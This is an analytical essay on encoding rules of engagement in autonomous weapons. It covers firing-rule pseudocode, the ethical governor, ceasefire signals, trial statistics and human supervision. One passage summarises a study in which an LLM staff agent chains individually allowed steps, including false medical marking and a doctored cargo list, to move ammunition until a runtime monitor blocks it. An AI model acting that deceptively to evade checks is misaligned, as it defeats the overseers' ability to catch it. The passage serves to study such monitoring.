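Designers can easily program a rule that lets software block a connection but not alter somebody else's computer, because the software can distinguish those two actions. "Imminent" and "reasonable" are harder to program because no sensor measures either. Designers have to substitute quantities a machine can compute, such as distance, time to arrival or an estimated probability of attack, and then test how often the substitute gives the wrong answer.

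### Three rules and one ambiguous contact

Suppose a destroyer's radar detects an object nine kilometres away, flying low and straight towards the ship at 150 metres a second. It will arrive in 60 seconds and has not answered radio calls. It could be a slow cruise missile or a small jet whose radio has failed. The ship's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that it is attacking, and the estimate is well calibrated.

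One way to write the licence is to set fixed limits on the target's type, place, time and trajectory:

```
IF the contact is an airborne object
   AND it is within 6 km of the ship
   AND the crew turned this mode on less than 4 hours ago
   AND its speed is between 100 and 1,000 metres a second
   AND its path passes within 200 metres of the ship
THEN fire
ELSE hold fire
```

Another is to require a level of confidence, which the cost rule for firing thresholds can supply.

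```
p = estimated probability that the contact is attacking
IF p is at least 90% THEN fire
ELSE hold fire and keep updating p
```

A graded response starts with harmless measures and becomes more forceful as the contact gets closer:

```
IF the contact is on course for the ship THEN
   IF more than 40 seconds remain: launch warning flares, begin a turn
   ELSE IF more than 20 seconds remain: jam its guidance
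   ELSE fire
ELSE hold fire
```

The table shows the results, assuming that nothing happens to change the 70 per cent estimate under the confidence rule.

| What the contact really is | Fixed limits | 90 per cent confidence | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jet whose pilot would turn away on seeing flares | Fires at 6 km | Holds fire | Warns, then holds fire as the jet turns |
| A jet whose pilot would not notice flares | Fires at 6 km | Holds fire | Fires at 3 km |
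| A missile | Fires at 6 km | Holds fire, and the missile may hit | Fires at 3 km |

Each rule gets at least one case wrong. Under the fixed limits, the system shoots down both jets, but a lawyer can read the limits, and testers can check each one with contacts just inside and just outside it. Under the confidence rule, the system spares the jets but lets the missile through. If the threshold were 12 per cent, the figure given earlier for a destroyer facing a possible business jet, it would fire at all three immediately. The graded response saves one jet, but it leaves 20 seconds to stop a missile rather than 40, which may allow only one attempt instead of two.

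The graded rule also makes no use of the evidence in a contact's reaction to a warning. Suppose 80 per cent of harmless pilots would turn away on seeing flares and a missile never would. If the contact keeps coming, the probability of an attack rises from 70 to 92 per cent, which satisfies the confidence rule. If cloud hides the flares and only 20 per cent of harmless pilots would turn away, the probability rises only to 74 per cent.

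A sensible design would therefore combine fixed limits as an outer boundary, a warning if time allows, and a required level of confidence before firing. It would still sometimes kill a pilot who noticed nothing. The milder steps are not always safe either. In Deeks's underwater encounter, jamming led to warning shots and then to missiles.

### Warnings that people understand

A warning is useful evidence only if its recipients understand it. Zhu and colleagues, who imagined the delivery robot following a pedestrian at night, consider what makes people feel threatened by a robot. Their paper is about people defending themselves against robots, so it gives no rule for a robot that uses force.

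One proposal starts from two requirements of American self-defence law: a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. To avoid giving people reason to believe it is about to harm them, a robot should be easy to notice and should signal what it will do next, as a car does with its indicators. Explaining afterwards is of little use if a passer-by has already left. On proportionality, the proposal is that companies publicly promise to value a person's safety above the robot's, even if the person destroys the robot.

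Signals that work between people may fail when a robot gives them. In the American case *Rowe v. United States*, a man who had kicked somebody regained his right to self-defence by stepping back, because people generally understand that as withdrawing from a fight. Zhu and colleagues imagine a legged robot that bumps into someone at a blind corner and then sits down. Its designers consider this safe, but the person finds it unpredictable and feels threatened. Zhu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly.

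The paper's demonstration consists of three invented encounters, with no experiment or working robot. It makes a good case for studying how people interpret a machine's behaviour, but does not show that any particular behaviour prevents violence. Such research matters more for a sentry gun that treats disobedience as a sign of hostility than for a delivery robot, because a person who misunderstands the gun's warning may die.

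### The ethical governor and its successors

The best-known attempt to program the law of armed conflict into a weapon is the *ethical governor*, which Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech built as a prototype in about 2009. It sat between a simulated drone's controls and weapons and checked each proposed attack. An attack passed only if it broke no active prohibition and at least one of the mission's rules required it. The governor then searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders.

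In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital and a block of flats. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi.

The prototype showed that software can apply written rules to facts it already has. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately enough, and the simulation did not test that assumption. A governor would not have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the governor would have received the same wrong classification. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, said it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system.

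*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes later work, including programs that simulate the consequences of each possible action and methods for proving that such programs follow their rules. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time instead of one action at a time. That would suit a crisis in which each move looks acceptable but the sequence leads to a battle.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on software that helps military staff. In its example, an agent obtains protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list so that only the free text mentions ammunition. No single step breaks a rule, but the monitor checks place, timing and wording together and blocks the crossing. In simulations, the combined checks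 stopped every attack with no false alarms, while using only one or two of them let a substantial share through.

Two features of this monitor would be useful in a weapon. It can return an inconclusive result, and it assesses only observable facts, because it cannot establish whether anyone meant to deceive. Kekatos and colleagues could adopt a precautionary policy of blocking doubtful actions because delaying a staff request usually does limited harm, but a ship's gun that holds fire in every doubtful case may let a missile through.

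Rules of engagement change between missions, so commanders also need a way to update a machine's limits. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) keeps the rules in a separate model that developers can modify easily. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a programmable clause to each relevant paragraph of a military order. The clause states a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and whom it must notify. A chip aboard the vehicle would enforce these clauses even without a radio link. The paper applies the design to a fictional mountain search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. The design is detailed, but there is no evidence yet that it works in combat.

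### When a weapon does not know that the war is over

An enemy destroyer is a lawful target during a war, but after a ceasefire a submarine may fire at it only in self-defence. An autonomous submarine that has lost contact with its commanders may have no information about whether a ceasefire is in force. Leys compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought on 8 January 1815, two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. The United States had not yet ratified the treaty, but the soldiers did not know that it existed. A modern equivalent might involve the American CAPTOR mine, which detects passing submarines and releases a torpedo. A single torpedo released during a ceasefire could cause peace talks to fail.

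Leys proposes a "jus ad bellum switch", a signal sent to a weapon to indicate whether hostilities continue. Very low frequency radio carries too little data to steer a submarine, but enough to send this signal. While the signal indicates war, the submarine may torpedo an enemy destroyer it comes across. Once the signal indicates peace, the submarine may fire only if the destroyer poses a threat that meets the Caroline test.

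An enemy might fake the signal to make a whole fleet hold its fire. Leys replies that navies already face a similar problem in sending launch codes to nuclear submarines, and that a military unable to secure basic communications will probably lose anyway. This is reasonable for a large navy. The signal would still have to carry more than "war" or "peace" if a ceasefire covered only one stretch of coast. Leys also wants weapons to report attacks to their commanders. That would need a different channel, because a very low frequency transmitter requires an antenna far too large for a submarine.

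In case no signal gets through, he suggests a timer. If the submarine goes, say, 72 hours without confirmation that the war continues, it returns to a defensive setting, in which it stays on alert but stops hunting. But if a ceasefire begins one hour after the last confirmation, the submarine may go on attacking for another 71 hours. A 12-hour timer would reduce that danger, but an enemy could then stop the submarine from hunting by jamming its radio for half a day. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar rule for their drone, whose authority lapses at preset limits when it is out of contact.

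The signal and the timer only determine which of two sets of rules the submarine follows. Somebody still has to write the defensive rules, which must specify how to recognize an imminent attack.

Leys's remaining proposal is an "orange box", named after the flight recorders on airliners. Before firing in anticipatory self-defence, a weapon would send the data behind its decision to a friendly system. If a Harpy drone dived into a radar on a school roof, investigators could use the data to check whether Hamas had put the radar there. The data might also show how a hacker had got into the weapon, which would help protect others of the same type.

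Sending the data takes time and may reveal the weapon's position. Leys expects most weapons to have a network connection, but the submarine that needs a timer does not, so a strict duty to transmit before firing would prevent it from firing. A better rule would require transmission when the link works and a protected copy on board when it does not. A Harpy out of contact would still leave no record, since the drone destroys itself. A navy would have to accept the loss of evidence or forbid that drone to fire first.

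### What clean trials prove

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program applies its rules correctly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes such proofs for software that checks whether a self-driving car obeys traffic law. Such a proof does not establish that the car's sensors have detected the road correctly. Similarly, engineers need trials to measure how often a weapon misidentifies a jet as a missile.

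Suppose a navy wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a gun fires at fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless contacts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no false alarm in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power of *n*. The navy needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 29,956.

To show that the gun's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy needs about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. A test range that flew 20 aircraft past the gun every working day would take about six years. If one false alarm occurred, the navy would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The test would also reject many good guns. A gun with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30,000 trials. Showing a rate below one in a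 million would take about three million trials without a false alarm. Deeks's demand for very high confidence before deployment is therefore expensive to meet with real aircraft.

Failures to respond to a real attack must be measured in separate trials with simulated attackers. About 300 trials without such a failure would show a miss rate below 1 per cent. The two results need to be read together, because a gun that never fires would pass the false-alarm test.

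Simulation makes it practical to test a machine in many scenarios. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, awarded seven contracts for ways to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a machine is to do it. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can turn one written scenario into tens of thousands of variations. They tried it on a drone that searched for military equipment and reported it but did not fire.

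REBAR grades each trial's difficulty by factors such as rain, fog and altitude, and a success counts only at the level of the easiest factor. A drone that spots a vehicle through thick fog gets little credit if it was flying low at midday with no rain. This is properly cautious, but failing a task can raise a drone's score. In a worked example, a drone that fails the easiest of its three tasks in one of two runs scores 40 instead of 30, because the failed task drops out of the calculation. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 83 per cent, so anyone who quotes the score should also quote the confidence figure.

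Running thousands of variations also doesn't give testers thousands of independent trials. Suppose they build 30 scenes and run 1,000 versions of each. If every version of a scene gives the same result, the 30,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and passing them all shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 10 per cent.

Testers must also decide how to weigh different kinds of harm. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that software calculate the weights during simulations, while people design the measures beforehand and choose among the resulting plans. A measure that barely varies gets less weight, so casualties would count for less if they were similarly high in every scenario. This makes some sense for comparing plans, since a harm common to all of them doesn't help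 anyone choose between them. But it would be a bad way to decide whether to fire at all, because the harm common to every plan matters most in that decision.

### Why a good result may not travel

The calculation assumes that the contacts a weapon meets in service resemble those in its trials. Suppose a gun fires at one in a million ordinary aircraft, but at one in 200 small jets that fly low with a dead transponder. If such jets make up one in 1,000 of the trial contacts, the overall false alarm rate is about six in a million, and the gun will probably pass. Near an airfield where they make up one in 20, the same gun with the same software will fire at about one harmless contact in 4,000, which is two and a half times the limit.

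This is the danger of relying on a single reliability figure, an approach that *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects. Besides the rifle that jams in the desert, the article describes an anti-radiation missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If the missile hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed, and the article blames the people who used it in the wrong place.

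This argument is persuasive about the missile, whose users know its limits well, but it is less fair to operators in a case like the Patriot's, where the design and training were at fault. Even if the argument is accepted, a captain about to enter a busy strait still needs a false alarm rate for that strait, with that crew, and should treat a figure from the open ocean as weak evidence. A licence could enforce this by limiting automatic fire to the conditions the trials covered and requiring new trials after a software update.

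### When a supervisor can catch an error

A person who can stop a mistaken shot makes up for some of these gaps, if there is time. A Phalanx supervisor has about a minute at most, which may be enough to check one contact against a camera image or a flight plan. If ten contacts appear in that minute, that leaves six seconds for each. American policy exempts supervised guns from senior review when they defend against fast or numerous attacks, but those are the attacks in which a supervisor is probably least able to catch mistakes.

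Supervisors need separate information as well as time, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that information. Leys also warns of *automation bias*, in which people defer to a computer because they assume its output is scientific or fear being wrong if they overrule it. Armies may make this worse by training soldiers to trust their machines. Supervision is more promising for a sentry gun with a good camera, or for a swarm that has absorbed a first hit, because the supervisor may have minutes to look again, but a submarine out of contact has no supervisor.

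Effective supervisors would greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If they caught nine in ten of a gun's false alarms, the gun alone would need a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 1,000 to keep the combined rate at 1 in 10,000, and about 3,000 trials without a false alarm could show that. The navy would also have to test the supervisors. Catching all of 29 staged false alarms would show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least nine in ten.

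This works only if the staged errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A jet that the computer misclassifies as a missile will often look like one to a person reading the same radar, so the navy should build the drills from real contacts that were misclassified this way. It should run them unannounced on ordinary watches, since people are more alert when they expect a test. The drills also need simulated missiles among the false alarms, because a supervisor who cancelled every engagement would catch all 29 mistakes but leave the ship undefended.
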